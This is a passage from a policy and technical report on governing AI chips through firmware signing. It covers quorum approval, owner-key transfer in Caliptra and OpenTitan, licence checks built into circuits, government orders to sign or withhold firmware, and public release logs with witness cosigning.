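|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 5 | 0.00003% |
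| 2 | 2.2% | 4 | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.11% | 3 | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1 | 23% |

Requiring three of five is a reasonable compromise under these assumptions. Requiring all five would be very secure against theft, but almost one in four urgent repairs would be late.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) predicts that major states will insist on a veto over updates, because the other states could otherwise use a majority vote to throttle a type of chip or model that one state relies on. Its basic scheme therefore requires every approver to sign each update. The paper also considers giving states different numbers of votes, and says that a veto takes n − k votes, where k of the n votes are enough to pass an update. The correct number is n − k + 1. If three of five votes can pass an update, for example, a state with two votes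 cannot stop the other three.

In the basic scheme, each release also expires, for example after three months, and a chip with expired firmware locks itself. If negotiations over the next release failed, every chip would stop. The paper therefore proposes letting a majority of approvers postpone the current release's expiry.

An extension keeps the chips running but leaves any flaw unfixed. This matters most when a state has found a way around the restrictions on its own chips, because that state benefits from refusing to sign the fix.

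Extensions also create a new way to cheat. If an extension needs only one signature, an approver could join the others in signing a stricter release and secretly extend the old release for its own data centres, so that those chips can keep using the old rules. The paper suggests requiring more signatures for an extension, asking for attestation of the firmware version, or keeping the approvers' keys in devices that number each approval and refuse to sign two conflicting ones. Attestation would not catch chips that a state claimed to have lost, and the paper leaves the design of the numbering system to further research.

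An emergency rule that lowers k carries a similar risk, because an attacker would label a malicious image as an emergency repair. A safer rule would limit what the smaller group of signers can do. For instance, two parties might be able to tighten a setting but not replace the code that enforces it.

### Chips that check the owner's signature

Existing designs mostly divide authority between the manufacturer and the chip's owner. CHIPS Alliance describes Caliptra's manufacturer and owner signatures as "dual signature verification of equal imposition", so neither can replace the other. The owner can therefore refuse a release that the manufacturer has signed.

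If the manufacturer burned the owner's key hash into fuses, the chip would be hard to resell. CHIPS Alliance's transfer mechanism avoids this with two owner keys: a code key that signs firmware and a lock key that controls ownership.

1. The owner gives the chip both public keys. At first they last only until the power goes off.
2. To keep them, the owner signs a command with the private lock key. The chip writes both public keys to a record in ordinary flash memory.
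3. The chip protects the record with a code that depends on a secret unique to that chip and on the number of ownership fuses it has burned. It then burns one more fuse, and from then on requires a valid record at every start.
4. To release the chip, the owner signs a random challenge with the lock key. The chip burns another fuse, which permanently invalidates the old record.

Copying the record to another chip does not work, because the other chip has a different secret. Each change of state uses one fuse, so 128 fuses allow 64 rounds of locking and releasing. CHIPS Alliance's worked example gives 128 rounds, which contradicts its rule of one fuse per change.

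The manufacturer can keep a recovery key for chips whose record is damaged or missing. CHIPS Alliance describes this as the key with the highest privilege in the system. The key does not sign firmware, but using it removes the owner's lock and lets someone else claim the chip. A manufacturer can permanently disable this override by leaving the key's fuses blank. The owner is then safe from misuse of the key, but could lose the use of the chip if the record and all its backups were damaged.

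The same document notes that one key pair could serve as the owner key, the recovery key and the key that unlocks debugging, because the fuses store all three hashes in the same format, but adds that this is "not a security recommendation". Reusing the key would undo the separation by function, since anyone who stole it would gain all three powers.

#### Ownership transfer in OpenTitan

OpenTitan divides authority by stage of start-up. According to OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, the chip's manufacturer, called the Silicon Creator, signs the early replaceable code, which then checks the next stage against the Silicon Owner's keys. The owner can therefore sign its own firmware without asking the manufacturer, whereas a Caliptra owner shares approval of a release.

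A draft of the transfer procedure from OpenTitan gives the owner four kinds of key:

- The owner key signs the chip's configuration, which contains the other public keys. OpenTitan suggests keeping it in an offline HSM under a quorum.
- The unlock key allows a change of configuration or owner.
- The activate key confirms the change.
- Application keys sign the owner's firmware.

To sell a chip to a particular buyer, the current owner signs an unlock command that includes the buyer's public key and a random number from the chip. The buyer then installs its own configuration and firmware. If the firmware starts correctly, the buyer signs a command with its activate key and the chip locks again. If the start fails, the chip can go back to its existing firmware and the buyer can try again.

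The unlock key can open the chip to any new owner in its most permissive setting. Other settings limit the key to changes by the current ower or prevent it from unlocking the chip at all. An owner that never plans to resell its chips can therefore choose a stricter setting, which makes theft of the unlock key much less serious.

According to the draft, transfers need no "assistance (or interference)" from the manufacturer. In OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, however, either the Silicon Creator or the current owner endorses the new owner's keys. In an older copy of that document, the endorser can also restrict those keys to chips with particular fuse values, and a later transfer cannot remove the restriction. Those values can include device identifiers, so an endorsement could cover only specific chips. Anyone relying on the manufacturer to control resale should check which version a chip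 uses.

### Policies aimed at the owner

Owner-held keys protect the owner from thieves and from the manufacturer, but they can be useless or harmful when a policy is meant to restrict the owner.

The owner of an OpenTitan chip could remove a usage cap from the owner's part of the firmware by signing a version without it. To bind the owner, the cap would have to be in the code that the Silicon Creator signs, or in hardware. On a Caliptra chip, the owner controls one of the two required signatures and would need only the manufacturer's to run firmware without the cap.

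Giving the owner a vote in a quorum weakens the quorum in the same way. If the owner is one of five parties and three must sign, the owner needs only two signatures from the other four. With the earlier loss rates, the chance that at least two of those four keys are lost in five years is about 1.3%, roughly twelve times the 0.11% for a scheme without an owner vote. The same applies to a state that joins an international quorum and owns many chips.

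A regulator can still give the owner some protection by requiring the owner's signature as well as signatures from a quorum of outside parties. The owner could then block a malicious update, but its signature would not count toward the quorum needed to remove a restriction. The owner could also block an update that imposed a stricter rule, unless the chip stopped working without that update.

### Moving the licence check into circuits

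Joint approval makes it harder to replace the code that enforces a policy. Another approach is to put the licence check in circuits that firmware cannot change. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes adding thousands of small security blocks to each AI chip. Each block performs a simple operation that the chip needs, such as routing data, but only if it has a recent licence.

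Each block requests its own licence by sending out a random number for the authorising party to sign, then checks the reply with a public key built into the circuit. The block's usage allowance then counts down much as in the firmware scheme. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

Whoever signs the firmware can no longer delete the licence check, because the firmware only carries the random numbers and licences. A malicious firmware image could stop the chip by not delivering them, but it could not forge a licence. It might still help an owner run work through parts of the chip that no block controls, so Petrie recommends auditing the layout to confirm that no such path exists.

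#### The keys that remain

The authorising party's licence key now matters most. If someone destroys every copy, the chips stop permanently. Keeping more backups reduces this risk but gives thieves more places to steal the key from. Petrie recommends hardware security modules, backups in several places, a quorum of independent parties and different keys for different batches of chips. A quorum, as in Foster's plan to divide licensing between six countries, helps against both theft and loss.

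Storing the public key in mask ROM, as Petrie does, makes it harder to use different keys for different batches, because the pattern used to manufacture the chip determines the key's value. He prefers this to programming the key afterwards, which could allow mistakes or tampering. But a new key would require a change to the manufacturing pattern, so a manufacturer would probably use the same key on a very large number of chips. Fuses would make it cheaper to vary the key between batches, but would bring back the risk of mistakes or tampering.

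A built-in key is also permanent, so if a thief gets the licence key, no firmware update can make the blocks reject it. If the chip checked a separate signature from each member of a quorum, the members would be equally hard to change, and five regulators chosen at the design stage would keep that role for the life of the chip.

The number of licences creates another difficulty. In one calculation, Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips, and two licences per block per day. The authorising party would then make 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second, unless the design let one signature cover many blocks. No person could approve each one. Automated machines would need access to the licence key all day, which would leave it much more exposed than a firmware key that signs a few releases a week. People could still approve the list of chips that qualify, but an intruder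 in the automated service might be able to get licences for chips that are not on it.

Petrie also suggests mixing several kinds of block on one chip, with different signature schemes or with secret keys that the authorising party shares with each block. His main reason is to guard against a mathematical break in one scheme. The mix could also be used to require joint approval, because a chip needs nearly all its blocks to work. If one regulator held the keys for half the blocks and another held the rest, stealing one regulator's keys would not be enough to run the chip. The extra schemes would do little against theft if the same office held all the keys.

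#### Updateable rules or fixed circuits

A flexHEG processor can receive new rules and repairs, so its policy depends on whoever can approve an update. An embedded off-switch has no such update to misuse, but a flaw in its circuit is permanent, and enforcing a rule that nobody anticipated may require a new chip.

According to Ansari, the flexHEG enclosure is easier to harden physically than the off-switches, but the guarantee processor inside it is a single point of failure. The off-switches have no single point of failure in the chip, but their blocks are spread across its surface with no protective boundary around them all. He also notes that nobody has published how much performance a chip loses when all its data passes through a guarantee processor.

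Neither design can help soon. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such on-chip mechanisms, and that wide deployment would take another four years. If the work started at the end of 2026, wide deployment would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, a policy on existing chips has to rely on the firmware keys those chips already accept.

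## When a government orders a company to sign or to refuse

Until licence checks built into chips' circuits become common, a few companies will hold the keys that control which firmware AI chips can run. Those companies have offices, staff and customers in countries whose governments can give them orders. No public report describes a government ordering an AI chip maker to sign firmware, so the evidence comes mostly from disputes over phones, email and cloud storage.

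### Five demands

A government can ask for the private key itself and then sign images without the company's knowledge, as a thief could. In 2013 a US federal court ordered Lavabit, an encrypted email service, to hand over a different kind of key, the private key that protected its connections with all its customers, although investigators wanted access to only one account. Lavabit's founder, Ladar Levison, first supplied the key in tiny print. He provided it in usable form after the court imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day, and then closed the service. An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014 but did not decide whether the government could demand such a key, because Lavabit had not raised the argument in time.

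If a company keeps its signing key in a hardware security module (HSM) that cannot export it, the company can truthfully say that it has no copy to hand over. A court could still order the company to surrender the HSM and the smart cards that operate it.

A government can instead supply its own code and order the company to sign it. An HSM doesn't prevent this, and a rule requiring two approvers doesn't help much, because the order binds both. But the government would need to write firmware that works on the chip, which is hard without the source code.

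The government can solve that problem by ordering the company to write the altered code as well as sign it, because the company's engineers already know where the licence check is. Writing the code takes more of the company's time, so the company has a better case that the order is too burdensome. More employees also learn about the order.

An order to withhold an update or a licence involves no improper signature. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department restricted the supply of American technology to Huawei, putting Android updates for its phones at risk. A temporary licence allowed updates to existing phones until August 2020. Owners of AI chips would be worse off under offline licensing, because their chips would stop working when the licences ran out.

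An order to keep quiet usually comes with one of the other demands. It prevents the company from warning a regulator or its customers, who can then rely only on checks that work without the company's help.

| Demand | What still helps | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over the key | An HSM that cannot export it, signatures from other parties, segmentation | Two approvers, the company's signing records |
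| Sign supplied code | Signatures from other parties, attestation against a regulator's own list | An HSM, approvals by employees |
| Write and sign altered code | The same, plus independent builds from reviewed source code | An HSM, approvals by employees |
| Withhold an update or licence | Spare licences, a second issuer, copies of updates held abroad | An HSM, attestation, signatures from other parties |
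| Keep the order secret | Checks by the chip or by outsiders, such as a public log of signed releases | A promise to warn customers |

Revoking a key after handing it over would also limit the damage, but the order might forbid that. Segmentation gives less protection when the company does the signing, because one order can cover every key.

### Apple and the FBI in 2016

The best-known order to sign code concerned one iPhone. In December 2015, a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and police killed both attackers. The FBI recovered an iPhone 5C that the county had issued to the husband, Syed Rizwan Farook. The FBI had a search warrant and the county's consent, but nobody could supply the passcode. The phone imposed growing delays after wrong guesses and could erase its data after ten of them.

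On 16 February 2016 Sheri Pym, a federal magistrate judge, ordered Apple to give "reasonable technical assistance". Apple had to:

- turn off the automatic erase function
- let the FBI enter passcodes electronically instead of by hand
- remove any delay between guesses that the software added

The phone's hardware needed about 80 milliseconds per guess, so the FBI could then have tried every numeric passcode fairly quickly:

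> Four digits: 10,000 × 0.08 seconds = 800 seconds ≈ 13 minutes
>
> Six digits: 1,000,000 × 0.08 seconds = 80,000 seconds ≈ 22 hours

The order suggested that Apple supply a signed software file that would run from the phone's temporary memory, leave the stored data unchanged, and work only on that phone. Apple could keep the phone and the software on its premises while the FBI entered passcode guesses remotely. Apple could also propose another method or ask the court for relief.

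The FBI needed Apple because the iPhone's start-up code won't load system software without Apple's signature. In a footnote to a brief that March, the Justice Department said it had not asked for Apple's source code and signing key because it expected Apple to like that even less. It added that if Apple preferred to hand them over, that might take less work from Apple's programmers, and it cited the Lavabit ruling.

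#### The arguments

Pym issued the order under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". In 1977 the Supreme Court had relied on it to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The government argued that Apple was in a similar position because it had made the phone, still controlled what software the phone could run, and could help at little cost for a company of its size. The government also pointed out that it had a warrant and wanted to search only one phone, whose owner had agreed to the search.

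Apple replied that the telephone company had used its existing equipment, whereas Apple would have to create software it considered dangerous, which it estimated would take six to ten people two to four weeks. Congress had debated requiring companies to provide this kind of access but had not done so, and Apple argued that a court could not use an old general law to fill the gap. Apple also claimed that forcing it to write and sign code was compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts.

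The two sides disagreed most about how far the effects would spread. The government was right that the file could be limited to one phone, because if Apple's signature covered the phone's ID, changing the ID would invalidate the signature. But Apple could make a version for the next phone by changing the ID and signing again, so the next court would find the burden much smaller. Manhattan's district attorney said that February that his office had about 175 Apple devices it could not open.

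#### How it ended

On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had offered another way in. A week later it told the court that it had the data, and Pym cancelled the order.

In Brooklyn, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein had refused a similar request in February, in a drug case. He held that the All Writs Act did not give courts a power that Congress had considered but not granted. That phone ran older software, which Apple could bypass without writing new code. The government challenged his decision but withdrew its request when someone provided the passcode. No appeals court ruled on either case, and decisions by magistrate judges do not bind other courts.

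A chip maker therefore has no precedent to rely on in either direction. But under the All Writs Act, an order has to support a case already before the court. A warrant to search data on a GPU server might qualify, but an order to remove usage caps from every H100 would be much harder to connect to a single case.

### The UK's technical capability notices

The UK has a law written for demands like these, section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, which lets the Home Secretary give a technical capability notice to a postal or telecommunications operator. The notice requires the operator to build or maintain the ability to assist with warrants, but does not itself authorise surveillance. The government's *Explanatory Note* to the accompanying regulations lists the relevant warrants and authorisations, which cover interception, communications data (such as who contacted whom) and equipment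 interference (official hacking).

A UK government notice can require an operator to remove encryption it has applied. According to Computer Weekly's *Apple's appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over the UK's encryption 'backdoor'*, the Home Secretary must consult the operator and consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner must approve it. The operator can ask for a review and then appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears national security cases.

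The Home Office's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill* (2024), a letter to a member of the House of Lords, confirms that companies outside the UK also have a duty to comply with notices. However, under section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* as originally passed, the government can ask a court to enforce a notice against a foreign company only if the notice relates to interception or communications data. This excludes notices that relate only to equipment interference, the category that best fits a signed image for breaking into a device.

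#### Apple's dispute over iCloud

Apple offers an optional iCloud setting, Advanced Data Protection, under which only the user's devices hold the encryption keys. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the UK had ordered Apple to provide access to data protected this way. Apple stopped offering the setting to British users that month and challenged the order at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal in March.

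The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret. The tribunal refused in April, as Computer Weekly's *Court rejects Home Office bid for blanket secrecy in hearings* describes, and later arranged to hear the case on "assumed facts". On those facts, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office 'backdoor' seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users' data*, the notice covered all iCloud users worldwide and required Apple to remove encryption "where practicable".

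The United States objected, and on 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that the UK had agreed to drop the demand. The Financial Times reported on 1 October that the UK had issued another order in September. This order applies only to users in Britain, according to Singh's *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access*. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because of a "change of circumstances", and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

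On 19 November 2026 the tribunal's three judges confirmed that Apple had received a notice (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). According to Keenan and Basri (2026) in *The Ticker Tape*, this was the first time a British court or tribunal had publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes. The government had argued that confirmation would harm national security. But *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026), on Administrative Court Blog, points out that newspapers had already attributed the story to official sources and that the government had produced no assessment of any harm from the disclosures of April 2025.

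The judges did not decide whether the notice was lawful, and a full hearing should take place in the first half of 2027. Digitec's *iCloud backdoor* lists Apple's five grounds for challenging the notice. The one that matters most for firmware is Apple's argument that the Act does not let the government decide which security features a company offers.

#### What the notice would mean for a chip maker

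Nobody has tested whether a GPU maker counts as a telecommunications operator under the Act. NVIDIA also runs cloud services, which could bring at least part of the company under it. Even then, the power is meant for obtaining communications and data. Using it to remove a usage cap would stretch that purpose considerably, while using it to read a customer's data on a GPU would be closer to it.

The UK can also issue national security notices, which are broader but apply only to operators in the UK. Under *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions*, the law treats whatever a notice requires as lawful for all purposes. A company that signed harmful firmware to comply with a notice might have a defence in a British court, but not necessarily in a court elsewhere.

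Apple withdrew a feature instead of building a way into it, which suggests one way for a company to refuse part of a demand. A chip maker could likewise stop offering confidential computing in one country, though customers would notice.

A secret change to firmware might go unnoticed. The Act forbids a company to reveal a notice without permission, and the UK government used this rule to decide whom Apple could brief in the United States. Apple told Congress that it could speak to the Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but not to Congress, according to a letter from two American legislators that Carmichael and her colleagues quote. A regulator that relied on a company's signing key might likewise be unable to find out about an order. Asking the government may not help either, since in February 2026 the UK's information regulator, the ICO, let the Home Office refuse to confirm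 or deny that it held information about the Apple notice (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

### Australia's bar on systemic weaknesses

Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 is easier to apply to a chip maker. It covers companies that make or supply data processing devices for use in Australia, or that develop software for them. The government can request help, order a company to use an ability it already has, or order it to build a new one. The orders must help enforce laws against serious crime or protect national security. Revealing an order without permission is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

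The Act also contains the clearest limit in any of these laws. A notice has no effect if it would make a company build a "systemic weakness", one that affects a whole class of technology, into a form of electronic protection. A notice also cannot stop a company from repairing such a weakness, which gives some protection against orders to withhold a security update. An order to build a new capability cannot require one that removes encryption or other electronic protection.

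But a weakness introduced only into devices connected with a particular person does not count as systemic, unless it could put other people's information at risk. A firmware image that removes the licence check on every H100 looks systemic, assuming a court treats the check as electronic protection, while one that works only on a single suspect's GPU looks permitted. An image for one large cloud company is harder to classify, because the company's GPUs serve thousands of customers. No court has published a decision that settles which images count as systemic, or whether signing firmware is a kind of help the Act covers.

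A company can ask for an assessment of whether an order to build something new would create a systemic weakness, before the government issues the order. A technical expert and a retired judge carry out the assessment. This is a useful check, but outsiders can't learn how the assessors interpret the rule on systemic weaknesses because the process is secret.

### US surveillance and export powers

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government direct communications companies to help it collect foreigners' communications outside the United States. Companies must give the assistance needed and keep it secret, though they can object before a special court. In 2024 Congress widened the definition of companies covered to include other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. This definition could cover a data centre more easily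 than a company that only sells chips. The 2024 renewal ran only to April 2026, so the current law depends on what Congress has enacted since. No public ruling establishes whether "assistance" can include signing firmware.

Export law gives the US government more direct power over AI chips, but mostly the power to forbid. The Commerce Department can require a licence for exports of software as well as hardware, and can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, as it did in August 2022 when it restricted NVIDIA's sales of the A100 and H100 to China. The export rules also prohibit a company from servicing an item it knows was exported illegally. The department could use these powers to stop NVIDIA from sending updates to particular customers.

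An order to write and sign new firmware would make NVIDIA create a product, which export rules do not normally do. The department could get much the same result by approving exports only if the chips carried certain firmware. The Chip Security Act would also give it a specific duty to require some form of checking. Using these powers to change chips already sold is untested, particularly where the owners have not agreed.

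### China's National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which took effect in June 2017, requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. The law also requires the agencies to respect people's lawful rights. Penalties for obstruction include up to 15 days' detention.

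Lawyers advising Huawei argued that the law does not let the government force equipment companies to install backdoors and does not apply to foreign subsidiaries. The law does not mention backdoors or signing keys. Its critics reply that it imposes a broad duty and that a company has no independent court in which to challenge an order. The critics have the stronger argument for anyone relying on a signing key, because legal limits offer little protection if the company cannot enforce them in court.

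The law clearly applies to Chinese companies that make AI chips, such as Huawei, or servers for other companies' chips. It also applies to Chinese employees of foreign companies. There is no public case of an agency using the law to obtain a firmware signature, but because of the secrecy duty, this is weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

### China's questions for NVIDIA

China has raised the same fear about American chips. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, questioned NVIDIA over "serious security issues" with the H20, which NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market. According to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely.

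In its Chinese notice, the regulator claimed more narrowly that these technologies were already "mature" for NVIDIA's chips. It also mentioned that American lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips. It named no experts and published no code, test results or recorded network traffic. It asked NVIDIA to explain the risk and submit supporting documents.

NVIDIA denied the claim. Its chief security officer, David Reber, repeated the denial within a week, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compared built-in controls to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government scheme that would have encrypted calls while letting officials listen in. Researchers found serious flaws in the Clipper Chip. NVIDIA published no independent inspection of the H20 either.

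Public evidence does not prove the accusation. A remote shutdown would also be hard to carry out in a data centre that blocks outside connections, because the command could not reach the chips. A chip could instead stop working when it no longer received regular approval, but Chinese engineers would notice that quickly.

NVIDIA's denial doesn't solve the buyer's problem, because it describes the chips only as they are sold. Even if the denial is true, a government could later order NVIDIA to sign an update that disables them. NVIDIA argues in its post that established law requires companies to fix vulnerabilities, "not create them". The UK's notice to Apple makes that hard to accept as a general rule, whether or not the tribunal finds the notice lawful.

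### When obeying an order is the policy

Legal compulsion can be part of how a policy is meant to work. A licensing scheme needs a government that can make a company refuse unlicensed chips, and an export control would be useless if NVIDIA could ignore it. If a court ordered NVIDIA to sign an image that disabled a stolen cluster, the policy would be working as intended. The UK government defends its notices in similar terms. Its spokesperson said that elected governments and independent judges, not company boardrooms, should make decisions about public safety (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

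That argument is strongest when one country makes the policy and accepts responsibility for it. The United States can repeal its own export rules, so if it ordered NVIDIA to remove a restriction it had imposed, it would be changing its policy rather than defeating it. Buyers may object, but they knew the restriction was a US rule.

The position is different if several countries rely on the same restriction. Suppose they agree to cap the computing power each may use for training, and NVIDIA's firmware enforces the cap. The United States could secretly order NVIDIA to sign a version without the cap for American data centres, while chips elsewhere remained limited. Other governments would be worse off than with no agreement, because the cap would restrict them but not the United States.

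A government could also use the key against other countries. NVIDIA lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems among the equipment that contains its GPUs. Not all of this equipment uses the restricted AI chips, but a country whose hospitals and cloud services depended on licences from abroad would have to consider the threat of losing them in any dispute with the issuer, so the threat could work even if nobody carried it out.

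### Signers in several countries

The usual remedy is for each chip to require signatures from organisations in different countries. For example, there could be five signers, each in a different country, and any three could approve a firmware release.

| What governments do | Result |
|---|---|
| One orders its signer to approve a bad image | The chip refuses it, because two signatures are missing |
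| One orders its signer to refuse a repair | The other four can still approve it |
| Three act together | They can approve a bad image or block a repair |
| One controls the company that writes the code | All five may honestly sign an image with a hidden flaw |
| One controls a company that employs all five signers | It can obtain every signature |
| One controls the factory | Chips may leave with different public keys |

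The scheme does what its supporters claim against a single government acting through its own signer. Governments often act in groups, though. If n is the number of signers, k the number who must approve, and b the number in the largest group likely to cooperate, the scheme has to meet two conditions:

When a firmware signature requires k of n keyholders and a government can compel b of them, those b keyholders cannot force a signature if k ≥ b + 1, and they cannot block a repair if n − k ≥ b. Both conditions can hold only if n ≥ 2b + 1.

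Five signers, with three approvals required per release, are enough to withstand two governments acting together. The five members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance are the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If each had a signer, the scheme would need at least 11 signers and six approvals per release to withstand all five. It would be simpler to leave most of the alliance's members out of the scheme.

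#### One state with control of the company

Adding signers does not help if one government can dictate what they all sign. The engineers who understand NVIDIA's firmware work mainly for an American company, so foreign signers would have to review the code themselves. Petrie and colleagues want their proposed security processor to be fully open source and auditable, with a supply chain that satisfies every party. Those conditions matter as much as the number of signatures, but a company that keeps its firmware secret for commercial reasons would find them difficult to meet.

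Even with published code, signers would need their own experts and enough time to study each release, and this review would delay urgent repairs.

The signers must also be independent of the company. If NVIDIA put a signing office in Switzerland and staffed it with its own employees, an American court could order the parent company to instruct them. US law already takes this approach to data under the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires communications providers to produce data they control even if they store it abroad. Courts have not yet decided whether to treat a foreign subsidiary's signing key the same way, but an HSM's location is a weak defence if the company controls the people who operate it.

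A government can also put pressure on individual signers, even those who live in another country, if they have family in its territory or travel there. This is harder when the signing organisation has several approvers who are not all citizens of the same state.

Secrecy makes all these failures harder to detect. A British signer who received a secret notice could not warn the other four signers. If two more governments gave similar orders, each signer might believe it was the only one under pressure. The other countries should therefore test chips themselves and not treat a signer's silence as evidence that nothing is wrong.

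### Preparing for an order

A manufacturer can plan its response before an order arrives. One named lawyer should receive every demand, and nobody should sign anything until the lawyer has confirmed with the issuing court or agency that the demand is genuine. Hackers have obtained customer data from technology companies by sending forged emergency requests, and a forged order for a signature could do far more damage.

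A company that must obey a genuine order should ask for the narrowest version of it. Apple already limits its signatures in ordinary use. When an iPhone installs system software, Apple's server signs an approval for that phone's ID and a fresh random number, so the approval does not work on another phone. A chip maker could build the same check into new chips. For existing chips, it could at least include a device ID check in any firmware image it makes under an order.

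A company should keep any firmware image that a government orders it to sign out of its normal release system, and record the image's digest, the legal authority for signing it and the people involved. It should also get legal advice in every country where it has a signer, because obeying one government may be a crime under another's law. If possible, it should do this before choosing where to put its HSMs.

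A regulator that relies on the firmware can also prepare by asking the company to report orders as far as the law allows, and by writing into the contract that the regulator may collect attestation reports and sample chips without giving a reason. If it requested these only after becoming suspicious, a company under a secrecy order might have to refuse. Regular checks let the regulator find an altered firmware image without anyone at the company having to break the law.

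## Detecting a bad signed update, revoking the key and recovering

A chip that runs a harmful firmware image with a valid signature is working as designed, so the problem has to be detected from outside the chip. Chips already in use then have to be made to reject firmware they would normally accept. Both tasks are much easier if the manufacturer planned for them when designing the chip.

### Rebuilding and reviewing a release

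A reproducible build turns the same source code into the same bytes every time. Ordinary builds often don't, because the tools insert the date, a folder name, or a list of files in whatever order the computer read them. The manufacturer has to remove these differences and record the exact version of every tool. Anyone with the source code can then build the image and compare its digest with that of the signed release, calculated without the signature.

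Matching images from two builders rule out tampering during the build, of the kind that happened at SolarWinds, unless both used the same sabotaged compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. The builders therefore need to check where their tools came from. A match also doesn't show that the code is harmless.

Reviewers, preferably from outside the company, should check the source code for anything harmful. Their report should give the digest of the image they reviewed, because otherwise the manufacturer could show them one version and release another.

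Outsiders cannot do either check without the source code. Gu and colleagues found that most parts of NVIDIA's confidential computing system are closed, and that NVIDIA either builds them into the GPU or distributes them only as compiled programs. NVIDIA could let a regulator rebuild its firmware under a confidentiality agreement, but everyone else would have to trust the regulator's result.

### Recording every release in a public log

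Reviewers can only check images they know about. A thief will not submit an image for review, and a company under a secret order may be unable to submit one. A transparency log, a public append-only record of every signed release, is meant to expose such images. Web browsers already use similar logs for website certificates. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates that come without evidence that they are in public logs.

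For firmware, each entry would include the image's digest, version number and product. The log's operator combines the entries in a tree of hashes, as LMS does with its one-time keys, until one last hash is left. To prove that an image is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the chip uses them to recompute the last hash. With 32-byte hashes, the proof stays small even for a very large log:

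> 1,024 entries: 10 levels × 32 bytes = 320 bytes
>
> 1,048,576 entries: 20 levels × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

The operator signs the last hash together with the number of entries, and this signed summary is called a checkpoint. A similar proof shows that a new checkpoint includes everything in an older one, so the operator cannot delete an entry without alerting anyone who kept the older checkpoint. The proof can come with the image, so a chip without a network connection can check it.

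The chip's acceptance rule then has a third condition:

> Run the image only if the signature is valid **and** version ≥ rollback counter **and** the log contains the image's digest.

A thief with the signing key would have to publish a harmful image's digest in the log before any chip would run the image. The manufacturer could compare the log with its own release records, and an entry that matched no release would be strong evidence that someone else could use the key.

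The check for the third condition has to be in ROM, or in other code that the signing key cannot be used to replace. Otherwise the thief could sign start-up code that skips the check. A regulator can't tell from an unfamiliar digest what the image does, so it may want the log to require a copy of the image as well.

### Witness cosigning

A dishonest log operator could keep two versions of the log, showing chips the version that lists the harmful image and showing the public the version that omits it. A chip in a closed data centre could not detect this.

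*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2016) proposes that outside parties, called witnesses, sign each statement before any device accepts it. For a firmware log, each witness would check that the new checkpoint includes everything that witness signed before, keep a copy, and add its signature. The paper's method combines the signatures into one compact signature, which a device can check without contacting anyone. In a test, more than 8,000 witnesses signed a statement together in under two seconds.

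How many witness signatures a chip should require depends on how many witnesses might cheat. If up to two of ten are dishonest, requiring three signatures guarantees that at least one honest witness has seen the entry. Requiring seven also stops the operator from collecting enough signatures for two conflicting logs. The two logs would need 14 signatures, but the operator could get at most 12, because the eight honest witnesses would each sign only one log and the two dishonest ones could sign both.

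Unlike the parties in a quorum, witnesses confirm that they have seen a release, not that it is safe, so their computers can sign automatically and an urgent repair need not wait for a review. But witnessing does not stop a harmful image from running. It is most useful against an attacker who needs secrecy, such as an intelligence agency with a stolen key or a government that has ordered a company to sign in secret. A smuggler may not care that the image is public, as long as it works.

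### What is in use for firmware today

Manufacturers use parts of this approach, but rarely all of it. The open-source project coreboot, which makes start-up firmware for PCs and servers, supports reproducible builds. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, has run a review programme called S.A.F.E. since 2023. Approved security companies examine a device's firmware and publish short reports that identify the reviewed image by its hash.

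Google keeps a public log of the system images for its Pixel phones. Owners can check their phone's software against the log, but the phone will start without that check. Apple has gone further with Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some AI requests from its devices. It logs the software for these servers, and an iPhone sends data only to a server that can attest to running logged software.

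Apple's arrangement would suit existing AI chips better than a new rule in ROM, because the check happens outside the machine that runs the software. A regulator could likewise refuse to license a GPU unless its attested firmware was in a public log. So far, mostly small open-source projects use witness cosigning for firmware. Public descriptions of how NVIDIA's GPUs start up mention neither a log nor witnesses.

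### Attestation needs a separate list

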